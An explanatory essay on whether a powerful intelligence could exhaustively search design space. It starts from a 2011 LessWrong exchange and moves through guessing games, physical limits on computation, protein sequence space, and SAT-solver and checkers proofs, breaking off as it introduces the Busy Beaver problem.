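# Could a powerful enough intelligence search every possible design? Intelligent search, brute force and chance

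## The claim that a machine could search every design, and the reply

In computer science, search means looking through a set of possibilities for one that meets a stated test. A chess program searches among moves, and a burglar among the combinations of a safe. Invention can look like the same activity on a larger scale, in which the inventor has to find the designs that work among all the machines, molecules or programs that anybody could describe. Some people conclude that a powerful enough intelligence could discover things without luck by going through every possible design. Others reply that going through every design takes only patience, and that intelligence lies in finding a method that makes most of that work unnecessary.

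Both positions appear in a short 2011 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the comments under Alexander Kruel's essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, also interviewed researchers about the risks of AI between 2011 and 2013. Gyrodiot (2020) collected these interviews in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. An intelligence explosion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Intelligence explosion*, is a hypothesised event in which an advanced AI quickly becomes far more capable than people by repeatedly improving itself. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the idea that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

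Kruel doubted that self-improvement would run away like this, because each leap might need a discovery that nobody could predict. Kruel grants that intelligence has several advantages over evolution, such as planning ahead, running experiments and copying solutions from elsewhere, but argues that "both rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty".

One commenter objected to that sentence by repeating a claim they had read somewhere on the web, that "a sufficiently powerful intelligence could search all of design space" and so would not have to rely on luck. The commenter couldn't find the source again, so the claim has no known author, and the comment gives no argument for it. A weaker claim elsewhere in the same comments does come with a reason. It holds that further improvement could come from running trial and error faster, because evolution produced intelligence by that method.

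Another commenter replied that searching everything doesn't really capture the idea of intelligence. A patient calculator can reach the ten-billionth digit of pi by working through the whole calculation, whereas an intelligent one would find a way to reach it in about a minute on a desktop computer. The commenter called "dumb luck" a vaguely accurate label but said it treated discovery too much as a black box. This was a dig at Kruel, who had opened the essay by accusing believers in the intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as a black box that produces novelty.

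### A guessing game

A guessing game can introduce most of the terms needed to discuss this dispute. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and the other has to guess it. Each number in that range is a candidate, one of the possibilities the guesser is searching. The test is whether the candidate equals the number picked.

The guesser can start at 1 and work upwards. This is brute-force search, which tests candidates one by one and uses no information about the problem except whether each one passes the test. If the picker chose at random, the guesser needs about 500,000 guesses on average and a million at most. At one guess a second, without stopping, the average game lasts almost six days.

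Now suppose that after every wrong guess the picker must answer "higher" or "lower". The guesser starts with 500,000, then tries 750,000 if the answer is "higher" or 250,000 if it is "lower". Each answer rules out half of the remaining numbers, so a million candidates become 500,000, then 250,000, then 125,000. After nineteen wrong guesses at most one number is left, so the twentieth guess must be right. (In general, k guesses are enough for any range of up to 2^k − 1 numbers, and 2^20 − 1 is 1,048,575.) The game now takes at most 20 seconds instead of six days.

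The second guesser needs far fewer guesses than the first, without guessing any faster, because the problem has structure. Structure is any regularity in a problem that means one test also gives information about untested candidates. Whole numbers are in order, so the answer "higher" to a guess of 500,000 also rules out the 499,999 numbers below it. A shortcut is a method that uses structure to reach the answer in far fewer steps than brute force, and halving is a very clear example.

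The shortcut doesn't work without the hints. If the picker answers only "no", a guess of 500,000 eliminates just that number and leaves 999,999 candidates. The guesser can still jump to the middle of the range and then to the middle of one half, but no answer indicates which half to keep. Any order of guessing that avoids repeats again averages 500,000 guesses. The candidates, the test and the winning number are the same as before. The only difference is that the guesser learns less from each failure, and as a result a highly intelligent guesser does no better than an ordinary one.

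The one thing the genius could still exploit is knowledge of the picker, since people rarely choose at random. A guesser who suspects a birthday or 777,777 will try those first and often finish early. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb about which candidates to try first or skip, and it carries no guarantee. It also has to come from outside the game, since the guesser could not learn the picker's birthday from any number of "no" answers.

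A computer can quickly try a million possibilities one by one, but brute force becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. There are a million six-digit strings and ten million seven-digit ones, and every added digit multiplies the one-by-one guesser's work by ten. This is exponential growth, in which each added unit of problem size multiplies the work by a fixed factor. At 20 digits, a computer that makes a billion guesses a second needs nearly 1,600 years to finish an average game by brute force, while halving needs only 67 guesses.

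A faster machine helps the brute-force player little. With a thousandfold increase in speed, that player can search for a number only three digits longer in the same time. The same increase takes the halving player from 20 guesses to 20,000, enough to find a number about 6,000 digits long. Speed multiplies the number of trials, but the benefit depends on how much each trial reveals. This is a problem for the suggestion that self-improvement could be evolution's trial and error run faster.

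A design space is the set of all designs that somebody could write down in a given description language. All proteins of 100 amino acids form one. Each protein is described by a string of 100 letters, each standing for one of 20 chemical building blocks, and every added letter multiplies the number of possible proteins by 20. Computer programs are also strings of symbols, and an engineer can write a circuit as a list of parts and connections. Testing designs by brute force is therefore like playing the guessing game with very long numbers. The chance of success depends on whether a failed test rules out only that design, like the answer "no", or also shows where to look next, like "higher".

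A failure can teach us about many designs or rule out only one, and both kinds are common. When a bridge collapses at a joint, engineers learn something about every other bridge with that joint, including the ones nobody has built. When a thief tries a wrong password on a well-made lock, the thief learns only that this password is wrong. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a follow-up to Kruel's essay that appeared on LessWrong in March 2012, argues that the search for great discoveries is like guessing the password. It imagines a Babylonian mathematician whose mind runs on a supercomputer, and argues against expecting such a person to discover modern physics. That expectation, it says, assumes that the Babylonian "could brute-force conceptual revolutions" and pick better algorithms out of the space of solutions as if their locations were marked. The essay says that unknown unknowns "are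 not signposted", and that finding one is like finding a needle in a haystack.

In terms of the game, this is the claim that the picker only ever answers "no" to guesses about conceptual revolutions. The essay calls the opposite view pure speculation. That seems fair, but it is also speculation to say that there are never any clues about where to look. Some failed theories can narrow the field even if not every one points straight to its successor.

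### Three questions in one exchange

The two commenters under Kruel's essay were talking past each other a little. One said that a complete search would make luck unnecessary, and the other said that it is a poor picture of intelligence. They could both be right, because the exchange mixes three questions: whether a machine could cover all designs, whether covering them would be intelligent, and whether chance would then play no part.

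Whether a machine could search every design depends partly on arithmetic and physics, which the words "sufficiently powerful" obscure. On one reading the claim is true by definition, since any machine that doesn't finish was not powerful enough. In *noosphere89 s shortform*, noosphere89 makes the assumptions more explicit, arguing that with unbounded (though still finite) energy or time, one could learn every rule of a language simply by adding more of either until everything was understood. In real life, the laws of thermodynamics stand in the way, and so does combinatorial explosion, the multiplying of possibilities seen in the longer guessing games. This claim is much more careful than the one in the 2011 comment, and it gives no reason to think the machine could be built.

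"Search all" is ambiguous too. The player who halves the range tests at most 20 numbers, yet ends up knowing the status of all one million. This counts as exhaustive search, which settles the matter for every candidate, whether or not each is examined individually. Somebody who says that a machine could search all of design space might mean that it would build and test every design, which requires speed that exponential growth soon puts out of reach, or that it would rule out whole regions at once, which requires the space to have structure. The remark as reported in 2011 could mean either, and anyone who meant the second has already conceded most of the pi reply's point.

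*The Problem*, an essay that expects AI to surpass people by a wide margin, says that evolution has only begun to explore the design space of generally intelligent minds. If that is right, there is plenty left to find, but we shouldn't expect a machine to inspect every design merely by being faster, since evolution has explored so little of the space in billions of years.

According to the pi reply, searching every design would not be intelligent even if a machine managed it. The patient calculator has computational patience, the ability to carry out a very large number of steps, but not the ability to need fewer. The guessing game shows how people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether this is intelligence. With a million numbers and a computer, both players find the right answer almost at once, so an onlooker who saw only the answers could not tell which player had used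 more steps. Anyone who judges intelligence by results has to credit that player, while anyone who judges it by how few steps are needed does not.

noosphere89 comes down nearer to results. The argument about learning a language is aimed at the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that the answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following the rules is no understanding. noosphere89 thinks the example misleads because it quietly grants the room an enormous amount of computation, and that with so much available the understanding would be real. If so, patience on a large enough scale turns into the thing that the pi reply contrasts it with.

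Two other thought experiments prompt different intuitions about how much speed helps a mind. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* asks whether a chimpanzee's brain running a million times faster would quickly reach human-level intelligence, a question plainly meant to raise doubt. A commenter under Kruel's essay asks readers to picture a team of clever people working at a thousand times normal speed, and plainly expects them to be impressed. Nobody has run either experiment, so they are evidence only about intuitions. The two intuitions are compatible. A person who shares both thinks that speed multiplies whatever methods a mind already has, and that multiplying a chimpanzee's methods would not quickly produce human-level intelligence.

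The original objection to Kruel was about chance. In the version of the game where the picker answers only "no", a guesser who works through the entire list is certain to find the number, and only the time it takes depends on luck. One game in a hundred ends within the first 10,000 guesses, and one in a hundred takes more than 990,000. A guesser who has to stop after 10,000 guesses has a one in a hundred chance of success, or one in ten thousand trillion if the number has 20 digits. A brute-force searcher who has to stop early therefore depends on luck as much as someone buying lottery tickets. The player who is told "higher" or "lower" hardly depends on luck at all, needing about 19 guesses on average and never more than 20.

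So the reported claim is correct about a search that reaches the end, and the pi reply is consistent with this, since the patient calculator needs no luck to get its digit either. It is less clear whether the claim answers Kruel. The guesser knows from the start that the prize is a whole number in a certain range, and will recognise it on sight. Kruel's "unknown unknowns" are discoveries that nobody has yet thought to look for, so there may be no agreed list of candidates and no agreed test. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* makes this point in saying that a word like "optimization" has no meaning without well-defined goals. Someone who wants to replace luck with search therefore has to specify the description language and the test before asking how much computing power the search needs.

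## How large design spaces are and how much of one a machine could visit

Taken literally, searching all of design space means visiting every design and testing it. A machine can do that only if four things are true. The designs have to fit on a list, and the machine has to recognise one that works. There must be enough steps available to reach the end of the list, and each test must be cheap enough to repeat for every entry. (A proof can sometimes settle a whole class of designs without visiting any of them, but the literal claim doesn't rely on that.)

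### A list of everything

In his story "The Library of Babel", Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, nearly all of them gibberish. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), uses a version with rounder numbers. Each book has 500 pages of 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, so there are 100^1,000,000 books, a one followed by two million zeros. The observable universe has only about 10^80 particles. Dennett thought "astronomical" far too weak for such numbers and called them "Vast", with a capital letter.

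Dennett then describes the Library of Mendel, which contains every string of the four DNA letters that would fill 3,000 of those volumes, about the length of the human genome. There are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 such strings, including recipes for turnips and tigers. Dennett also argues that organisms and human inventions belong to one Design Space, in which descent and copying connect everything that actually exists.

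Listing the strings is easy, since a few lines of code would print them all in alphabetical order, given enough time. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Dennett cites, pointed out that two slim volumes, one containing a 0 and the other a 1, can replace the whole Library of Babel, because a reader who may reuse them can spell out any text in binary. A complete list is therefore of very little use, because an alphabet is enough to generate it.

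The list also includes only designs that can be written in its own alphabet. The Library of Mendel leaves out any life built on a different chemistry, and it may leave out some animals we can easily imagine. Dennett's example is a giraffe with green stripes, which is easy to describe, but there may be no DNA sequence that would produce one. A machine could therefore search the whole list without finding the design somebody wanted.

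### Knowing a good design on sight

The Library of Babel contains an accurate biography of you, including your death. It also contains huge numbers of biographies that are accurate until your thirtieth birthday and false after that. A reader could not tell which one is true without already knowing how your life will go. Search can replace knowledge only where checking an answer is easier than knowing it in advance, as it is with a combination lock.

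Whether a DNA string passes the test depends on what reads it. Dennett notes that a complete set of dinosaur DNA would not produce a dinosaur without the living machinery that turns DNA into an animal, which is also extinct. A tiger also needs air and prey, so the same genome can pass the test on one planet or in one era and fail it in another. Whoever sets up the search therefore has to specify the surroundings as well as the strings.

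Searching through programs raises a different problem. The obvious way to test a program is to run it, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. The searcher can run all the programs in turns, a few steps each, so that an endless one doesn't hold up the rest. If some program gives an answer that the searcher can check, this method will eventually find it. But however long the searcher waits, a program that has produced nothing so far might be useless or just slow. A time limit lets the search finish, but the search then shows only what each program does within that limit.

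### How far the universe's computing would go

Suppose we have a complete list of designs and a working test that takes a single operation. The number of designs to test is very large even when each design is small. A small protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^130. There are 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, and each is only as long as 125 characters of plain text, less than a full text message.

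Physics limits how many operations any computer can perform, however clever its design. In *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. A machine's mass fixes its energy, by Einstein's E = mc². The machine has to represent information physically, for instance as energy levels, and quantum mechanics limits how finely it can distinguish those levels in a given time. At that rate, a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most about 10^93 bits.

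Bremermann's example of a hopeless search, a problem with 300 yes-or-no choices, is slightly too pessimistic. There are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, so the Earth-sized computer could process nearly 500 bits for each. With 310 choices, it could not process even one bit for each.

Other physicists objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd gets a similar figure from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. The theorem implies that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into usable energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, compared with Bremermann's 2 × 10^50 bits per second. Adding processors does not raise the total, because if the machine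 divides its energy among N logic gates, each gate runs N times more slowly.

Two years later, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same theorem to everything in the observable universe. The energy in each unit of volume is the density of matter, ρ, times c². The volume is about (ct)³, where t is the age of the universe. Multiplying these gives the total energy, dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives operations so far:

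operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120

This upper limit assumes that all the matter in the universe has done nothing but compute since the Big Bang. Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by the time he wrote had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations, and he meant that as an overestimate.

A space of n bits has 2^n candidates, so a budget of 10^120 operations covers about 399 bits at one operation per candidate.

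| Computing available | Steps | Bits covered at one step per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built by about 2002 | 2 × 10^31 | 104 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, for the age of the Earth | 10^93 | 309 |
| The observable universe so far | 10^120 | 399 |

Specifying one protein of 100 amino acids takes 432 bits. If the universe had been testing possible proteins since it began, it would by now have finished those of 92 amino acids, but it would have tested only about one in 13 billion of those with 100. If it had been testing 1,000-bit programs instead, it would have tested one in 10^181.

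A bigger computer hardly changes this, since doubling it adds exactly one bit. Getting from 399 bits to 1,000 would take about 600 doublings. For the same reason, an error in Lloyd's estimate would matter little. If the estimate is ten billion times too low, the limit rises by 33 bits. In Lloyd's formula, the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so waiting until the universe is twice as old would add two bits. Quantum search needs far fewer steps, but it would raise the limit only to about 800 bits. Bremermann concluded that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity".

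### Whether the space is smaller than it looks

The best objection to these numbers is that they count the same design many times. Dennett's library has about 100 million versions of *Moby Dick* that differ from the original by one character, and almost any of them would satisfy a reader. If designs come in large groups that work equally well, a machine needs to visit only one design in each group.

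The chemists Dryden, Thomson and White make this case for proteins in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* (2008). They regard 20^100 as a straw man because the exact identity of most amino acids in a protein doesn't matter. Often it matters only whether a position attracts or repels water. Treating the amino acids as two kinds instead of 20 cuts the space for a chain of 100 to 2^100, or about 10^30. If only the 33 or so positions on the surface matter, it falls to about 10^10. Many proteins are also assembled from units of about 50 amino acids, and even with all 20 kinds there are only about 10^65 possible units of that length.

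Dryden and colleagues then estimate how many sequences life has tried in four billion years. Their upper estimate assumes 10^30 bacteria with 10,000 genes each, and that every gene is unique and turns into a completely new one every year, which gives 4 × 10^43 sequences. Their lower estimate assumes a billion species with 1,000 unique sequences each and gives 4 × 10^21. (They say that only one sequence per species changes each year, which would give about 4 × 10^18 instead.) They conclude that life may well have explored all of protein space, for practical purposes.

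Some of the arithmetic is looser than that conclusion suggests. The upper estimate covers every chain of 33 amino acids with all 20 kinds. The paper says it also covers chains of 50 with eight kinds and chains of 100 with three, but the number of possible chains exceeds the estimate about 36 times in the first case and 13,000 times in the second. The estimate would cover chains of 50 with seven kinds and chains of 100 with two. This weakens the paper's claim but doesn't refute it, because the claim depends on how few kinds of amino acid a working protein needs.

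A creationist critic, Sean Pitman, objected that complex functions need longer and more exact sequences than the 2008 paper considered. In *Does evolution follow a path both straight and wide?* (2009), Dryden replied that nature makes long proteins by joining short units, that there are probably only 1,000 to 10,000 distinct shapes of unit, and that a big protein often has a simpler job than a small one. Dryden also said that the limits were deliberately as generous as possible. In *Percolation in protein sequence space* (2017), Buchholz, Fademrecht and Pleiss accept the 2008 paper's figure of up to 10^43 sequences but call it infinitesimal beside the 10^400 possible sequences of a medium-sized protein.

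The most serious evidence against Dryden and colleagues comes from Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026), who measured how widely the members of real protein families have spread out in *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*. They counted the pairs of sequences that lie within a given distance of each other and measured how fast that count grows with the distance. The count grows faster for points on a surface than for points along a line, so its growth rate gives a number of dimensions for each family. A protein of 300 amino acids could in principle vary in hundreds of dimensions, but nearly all the families of vertebrate and bacterial proteins in the main samples had fewer than ten.

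Simulations suggest that members of a protein family stay in the same neighbourhood of possible sequences, even after billions of years, because they descend from one ancestral sequence and change by small steps. Isakova and colleagues estimate that the Gammaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria, have explored on average a fraction of about 10^-64 of the sequences that could work. They warn that their model overestimates the number of working sequences because it assumes that such sequences are as common far from known proteins as they are nearby.

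The two papers count different things. Dryden and colleagues are concerned with kinds of protein, and the unexplored sequences might mostly be variants of proteins that already exist. But the newer work does weaken their upper estimate of 4 × 10^43, which assumes that every gene is replaced from scratch each year. Isakova and colleagues cite an estimate of about one change per position since the last common ancestor of all life. The figure of 4 × 10^43 is therefore better read as an upper limit than as an estimate of how many sequences life has tried.

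If Dryden and colleagues were right about the groups, the space would shrink to 10^30 candidates. At one operation each, that is within the total that Lloyd gave for computers in 2002, so the literal claim would look much better. However, the reduction comes from decades of experiments on which amino acids can replace one another. A machine that uses this structure to skip equivalent sequences is taking a shortcut rather than visiting every sequence. It also has to know the groups before it starts, and nobody knows them for whole genomes. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Biological Babel*, no theory yet predicts where in the library the meaningful regions are.

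### What a test costs

The estimates so far assume that each test takes one operation, which is unrealistically few. Suppose instead that each candidate is a design for a brain the size of a fruit fly's, with 100,000 neurons, and that testing it means simulating it for a month. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so one test takes about 2.6 × 10^14 operations. The universe could then search a space of about 351 bits instead of 399. With Lloyd's estimate of all human computing, the figure falls from 104 bits to 56. The loss is about 48 bits in both cases, so it is proportionally larger for computers that people might actually build.

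Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar calculation for the whole evolution of nervous systems, to see whether engineers could get human-level AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. Testing the variants usually takes the most computation in such a program, because simulated creatures would have to grow, learn and behave before anyone could score them. The estimate therefore counts neurons. About 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each make 10^24 neurons, and other animals raise this to perhaps 10^25. Simulating a billion years of that many neurons within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are.

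The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. At the rate of progress that Shulman and Bostrom cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computers would barely reach the bottom of the range after another century. The bottom also looks too low, because the simulated neurons they describe that need the least computation give about 10^34.

Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could search with far less computation than evolution would need. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selection is for other things, such as resistance to parasites. A well-chosen artificial environment might also test intelligence faster than a copy of the natural one. They say that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no good way to tell which. These savings would come from searching more cleverly,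 so they would not help a search that relies on raw computing power alone.

The rerun would not search every design either. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, which is a tiny fraction of the number of possible genomes. Their figure for the rerun also holds only if evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. Every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if that happens on only one planet in 10^1000. If it is that rare, a single rerun would almost certainly fail.

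### Designs that somebody has to build

Some designs have to be tested physically, because nobody can yet calculate the result accurately enough. These tests use up materials, which faster computing does not supply. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* gives the limit for proteins. A collection with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10^47 different proteins of 100 amino acids, and making every possible one would take about 10^82 more Earths. Even for chains of 37 amino acids, the Earth does not have enough mass to make one molecule of each.

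Trials also take time. Suppose a computer needs one day to propose a new battery, and a laboratory needs 29 days of charging and discharging to find out whether it lasts. A computer a million times faster would shorten each round from 30 days to just over 29. More laboratories can test more batteries at once, but if each new proposal depends on the last result, the rounds still have to happen one after another.

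Protein engineers search only part of the design space because they can't test every protein. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, a 2023 review, says that there will never be enough resources to make all the sequences, let alone screen them. It says the biologist John Maynard Smith observed that working proteins must have working neighbours, or natural selection could not move from one to the next. An engineer can therefore start from a protein that does the job badly and try small changes to it.

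An accurate simulation could replace many trials, but checking its accuracy also takes trials. Isakova and colleagues point out that experiments on AI-designed proteins often test only whether the protein folds and dissolves, not its biological function. The models that design these proteins have learned mainly from natural proteins, which come from a tiny part of the space of possible proteins. To train better models, the researchers recommend making and testing proteins well outside the region that evolution has explored.

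## Ruling out every possibility without checking each one

No machine could check every protein of 100 amino acids, but a searcher can sometimes settle a question about every candidate by checking very few of them, as the halving player does in the guessing game. That search is exhaustive even though it doesn't use brute force, because exhaustiveness depends on how much a search has settled when it stops, not on how it searches. A thief who tries half the combinations of a safe and gives up has used brute force, but his search isn't exhaustive because he hasn't ruled out the rest.

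Covering every possibility matters most when the goal is to prove that none of them works. To prove that some key on a ring opens a door, you only need to find one that does, but to prove that none does, you have to rule out all of them.

### Dominoes on a damaged chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each covers two neighbouring squares?

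A domino could lie in 108 places, and there are about 10^27 ways to choose 31 of them. A computer that tested a billion choices a second would need 35 billion years to check them all, more than twice the age of the universe.

A sensible person would put the dominoes down one at a time and go back as soon as something went wrong. If the first two overlap, no arrangement of the other 29 can fix that, so the searcher can skip all of the nearly 10^26 choices that include that pair. Dropping a whole branch of possibilities because of something they have in common is called pruning. With pruning, a computer can finish the search on an ordinary chessboard, but the work still grows very quickly on larger boards.

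Counting colours settles the puzzle in a minute. A full chessboard has 32 black squares and 32 white ones. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing two white ones leaves 30 white squares and 32 black. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one of each, and 31 dominoes would have to cover 31 white squares. There are only 30, so none of the 10^27 choices works. The same argument works for a board with 1,000 squares on each side, with no extra effort.

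The puzzle would be just as impossible on a plain board, so whoever solves it this way has to think of adding the colours. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) shows how much work a computer must do without that idea. The paper describes the puzzle with one true-or-false variable for each place a domino could lie, plus a list of conditions, called clauses, which together require exactly one domino on each square. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, or proves that none exist. For a board of 20 by 20, the solver Kissat produces a proof with more than 65 million clauses. Better engineering would not solve the problem, because any proof that uses only resolution, a basic rule for combining two clauses into a third, must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

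Bryant and colleagues got around this by adding new variables that keep a running count across the columns. The count records only the remainder after division by three, which is enough to detect a surplus of two squares. This let them generate proofs for boards more than 1,000 squares wide, although checking them became impractical beyond a width of 420.

In that case people supplied the idea of counting, but AI systems can now do some of this work. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had a coding agent write a new SAT solver for each of 189 families of problems. Many of these solvers recover structure that the translation into clauses had hidden. One detects that its clauses describe rooks on a chessboard, and proves the task impossible because the board has too few rows for that many rooks. On a measure that combines speed with the number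 of problems solved, the new solvers scored on average five times better than the best of four competition-winning solvers, even including the time to check the answers. But the agent mostly found known methods that fitted each family rather than inventing new ones, and 97% of the new solvers check for the expected structure and reject problems that lack it.

Counting colours has limits too, because it misses some impossible boards. Suppose we start with a full board and remove the two squares next to one corner, then two squares of the opposite colour somewhere else, leaving the corner itself in place. There are now 30 squares of each colour, so the count doesn't rule out a covering. But no domino can cover the corner square, because both its neighbours are gone.

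### Three very large searches

Researchers have settled much larger questions by combining several reductions of this kind. Three of the best known involve checkers, a puzzle about square numbers, and the running time of very small programs.

| Question | Possibilities | Examined | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can either player force a win at checkers? | 5 × 10^20 positions | About 1.4 × 10^14 positions | Dozens of computers, 1989–1996 and 2001–2007 |
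| Can the numbers from 1 to 7,825 go into two groups with no Pythagorean triple in either? | 2^7825 splits, or about 10^2356 | A million cases, divided again into billions | 35,000 processor-hours |
| How long can a five-state Turing machine run before it halts? | 16,679,880,978,201 machines | 181,385,789 machines | 45 minutes on 13 processor cores |

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Starting from the end of the game, they calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the results from each stage to calculate the next. This gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs then searched forward from the start of the game, examining very roughly 10^14 more positions, until they reached ones in the database.

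The forward search could skip most positions by using alpha-beta pruning. Suppose Black opens by moving a piece from square 12 to square 16. To prove that this does not win for Black, the researchers needed only one good reply for White. After that reply, they had to examine all seven of Black's possible next moves, since Black could play any of them. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number of positions to search to about the square root of the total. There are roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, and the proof needed only 19 of them.

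Schaeffer and colleagues call the approach brute force because the programs needed very little knowledge of checkers. It wasn't brute force in the stricter sense of checking every position, since they examined only about one in 3.6 million. Speed still mattered. The database of positions with up to eight pieces took seven years to build starting in 1989, but only a month in 2001.

The program can hold a draw against anything an opponent tries, but nobody has calculated the result of every position, including those that arise only after bad play by both sides. That would take a database with 5 × 10^20 entries, which the researchers considered impractical in 2007.

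### Learning from a failed case

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups with no such triple inside either group. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but including 7,825 makes it impossible.

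The method is easier to follow on a small problem from Heule and Kullmann (2017), in *The Science of Brute Force*. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that whenever two different numbers add up to a third, as in 1 + 2 = 3, the three are not all the same colour. There are 512 possible colourings. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. Then 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and those three numbers are all red, so 1 and 3 cannot both be blue.

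This failure depended only on the colours of 1 and 3, so it rules out all 128 colourings in which both are blue. The solver learns from the failed case by adding "1 and 3 are not both blue" to its list of clauses, so it never tries that combination again. Swapping red and blue throughout turns any valid colouring into another valid one, so 1 and 3 cannot both be red either. If 1 is blue and 3 is red, two more short chains rule out the remaining options, one with 5 blue and the other with 5 red. These three chains, together with their colour-swapped versions, rule out all 512 colourings.

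Heule, Kullmann and Marek did the same thing on a huge scale. They first removed every triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple, because that number can always go into whichever group splits the triple up. Removing one triple may leave another number with only one, and repeating this left 3,745 numbers to place. Since the two groups are interchangeable, they also put 2,520, the number in the most triples, into one group from the start, which halved the remaining possibilities.

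That still left 2^3744 splits, far more than any physical computer could visit. A program then divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the placement of between 12 and 49 numbers in each, choosing them by how much they would determine about the placement of the rest. It divided each case again, and the solver reused what it had learned from one part of a case in the next. The researchers estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor-hours with the program's standard heuristic for choosing numbers. Adjusting the heuristic cut this to 35,000, or about two days on 800 cores. A poor heuristic would only have wasted time, since the solver had to rule out every case anyway.

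Such a proof can go wrong if one of the cases contains a mistake or if the cases miss a possibility. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, tested for both with a checker they had formally proved correct. The checker took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases cover every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each case is impossible.

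### Whether a 200-terabyte proof explains anything

The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and Heule and Kullmann acknowledge that some people doubted it had any "meaning". The usual complaint is that proofs like this don't help anybody understand the problem and are hard to generalise. Heule, Kullmann and Marek had themselves written that, to a human reader, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

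Heule and Kullmann reply that the solver's work is a kind of reasoning, which they call "brute reasoning". Brute force alone could not have worked through 2^7825 splits. They also argue that knowledge can matter more than understanding. Engineers use the same solvers to look for faults in computer chips and railway systems, and they can use a proof that nobody could read to check whether a design is safe. Finally, some true statements may have no short proof, so mathematicians who refused long ones would leave random gaps in what they know.

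The claim that this is reasoning seems right, because every step follows from earlier ones and a single step can rule out an enormous number of splits. It is much harder to tell whether a short proof exists. A solver's long proof is poor evidence that there isn't one, because Kissat also needs 65 million clauses for a chessboard puzzle with a solution that a child can follow. In another famous problem, about how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can balance, a SAT solver settled one case by a huge computation, and a general mathematical proof came later. Heule, Kullmann and Marek left open whether the same could happen with Pythagorean triples.

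Their computation does show why no valid split extends to 7,825. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But they have no explanation for why those four numbers must be placed this way other than the computation itself.

### Programs that never stop

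A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of instructions. If it has five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries, each with 21 options (20 instructions, or a blank that makes the machine halt). The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the maximum, somebody had to show that every other machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

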